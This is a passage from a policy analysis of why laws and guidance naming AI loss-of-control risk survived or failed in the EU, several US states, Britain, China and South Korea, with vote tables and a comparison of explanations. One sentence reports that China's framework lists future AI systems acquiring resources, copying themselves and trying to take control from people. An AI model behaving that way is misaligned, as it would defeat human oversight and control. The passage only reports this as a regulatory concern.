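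EU legislators, by contrast, left the definition to others. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the Commission nine months earlier. They revised the text over several rounds, with comments from companies, campaigners and other specialists. As a result, people who studied the risk for a living wrote the definition, and no minister had to defend it in a parliamentary debate.

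Delegation had limits, however. The Commission still had to publish the Code, and it could have asked for a weaker one.

The habit of reusing earlier wording does not explain the summits' statements well, because the diplomats in Paris could have copied the Bletchley wording but did not. Utah's bill followed the New York and California laws, according to the Associated Press, but it failed. Existing wording makes the risk easy to include, but a bill still needs political support to become law.

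New York and Illinois copied California's wording, so the three laws are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Party control and public opinion

At first sight, party explains a great deal. A Republican president revoked a Democratic president's order, and the three states with frontier laws all had Democratic governors and legislatures. The votes are less tidy:

| Bill | Senate | Lower house | Governor |
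|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 32 to 1 | 48 to 15 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 29 to 8 | 59 to 7 | Signed |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 52 to 5 | 110 to 0 | Signed |

SB 1047 fits this explanation worst. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and the bill passed easily, but the governor vetoed it. A year later, under the same party and the same governor, SB 53 became law. The figures for SB 1047 are from CalMatters (2024) and those for SB 53 are from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

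Some Republicans supported state AI bills. In Illinois, every House Republican who voted supported SB 315, after amendments addressed some concerns of Republican senators. A Republican sponsored Utah's HB 286.

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Republicans were among the 37, but supporters could easily misuse this vote because it came before the amendments of July and September and was not on the final text. When the bill returned to the Senate in September, eight senators opposed it.

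Party loyalty may matter more when the president takes a side. The Associated Press reports that Florida's House refused to advance an AI bill backed by the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and that the speaker cited Trump's preference for federal regulation as a reason. The bill was about chatbots and parents' control over their children's use of them, so the case shows how such pressure works but is weak evidence about policy on loss of control.

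Polls show wide support for regulation. Janssen cites a New York poll from June 2025 with 84% in favour of the RAISE Act. News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* mentions a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted AI safety standards even if development slowed. Neither result is specifically about loss of control, and a person could support both the act and safety standards while worrying only about scams or job losses.

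Public opinion also does not explain why the federal government and the states acted differently. If four in five Americans want safety standards, the same public was subject to both the federal repeal and the state laws. Public support probably made it safer for legislators to vote yes.

### Britain, China and South Korea

Countries outside the main comparison help test these explanations and the claim that the wording survived mainly in US states and the EU.

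Britain has no law on frontier AI. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised one, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had not yet delivered. The paper describes a government torn between economic growth and reducing risk, with less influence over AI companies than the United States has and a smaller market than the EU's. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

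The UK AI Security Institute has studied loss of control throughout, so the research can be done without a statute. Money and staff may matter more. In the same statement, the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter note that the British institute "does not even have regulation to enforce" and call it a model for recruitment. It sought out specialists in person, including in California, hired quickly and paid far more than the usual government salary. But no frontier AI law would require a British developer that lost control of a model to tell the institute.

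The British case also weakens the party explanation. A centre-left government with a large majority promised a law but did not pass one, while Illinois legislators from both parties agreed on theirs.

China has kept the wording in official guidance. In September 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The risks it lists include future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to take control from people. A second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework does not itself impose fines on developers.

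South Korea did roughly the reverse. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents, but the article that creates this duty does not name loss of control. A company could comply with the literal text by assessing only misuse, although a regulator could ask for more.

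"Mainly in US states and the EU" is therefore too narrow a description of where governments still name the risk, but it is more accurate for binding rules that name it.

### The explanations against the cases

| Case | Legal form | Target | Cost | Drafting | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, revoked | Fits | No test | Does not fit | No test | Fits |
| Paris statement, wording dropped | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | No test |
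| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models kept | Partly | Fits | Partly | Fits | No test |
| SB 1047, vetoed | No test | Does not fit | Fits | No test | Does not fit |
| California SB 53, enacted | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| Colorado's law, replaced | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | No test | Does not fit |
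| Utah HB 286, failed | No test | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Partly |
| UK institute, work continued | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | No test | No test |

There is good evidence that legal form helps wording last once it is law, but legal form does not explain why anyone wrote the law. The evidence on drafting is the most direct, because the drafters named their sources and the copied phrases can be compared with them. The drafting explains the exact words in New York and Illinois, and the detail in the EU's Code.

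The effects of a rule's cost and its target are hard to separate, because a rule that covers only a few frontier developers also costs the economy little and gives few companies a reason to fight it. A narrow target was not enough to save SB 1047, which covered the same few developers as SB 53 but demanded much more of them. Colorado's replacement law requires little more than notices from companies, yet the FTC still singled it out, so its low cost did not protect it. Both factors probably matter, but two cases are too few to show which matters more.

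The effect of party control is the hardest to isolate. All three frontier laws come from states that Democrats govern, but the laws also share a text, a low cost and a narrow target. If a Republican state passed the same text, it would separate the effect of party control from those other factors. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, which could provide that test, particularly if the White House objects again.
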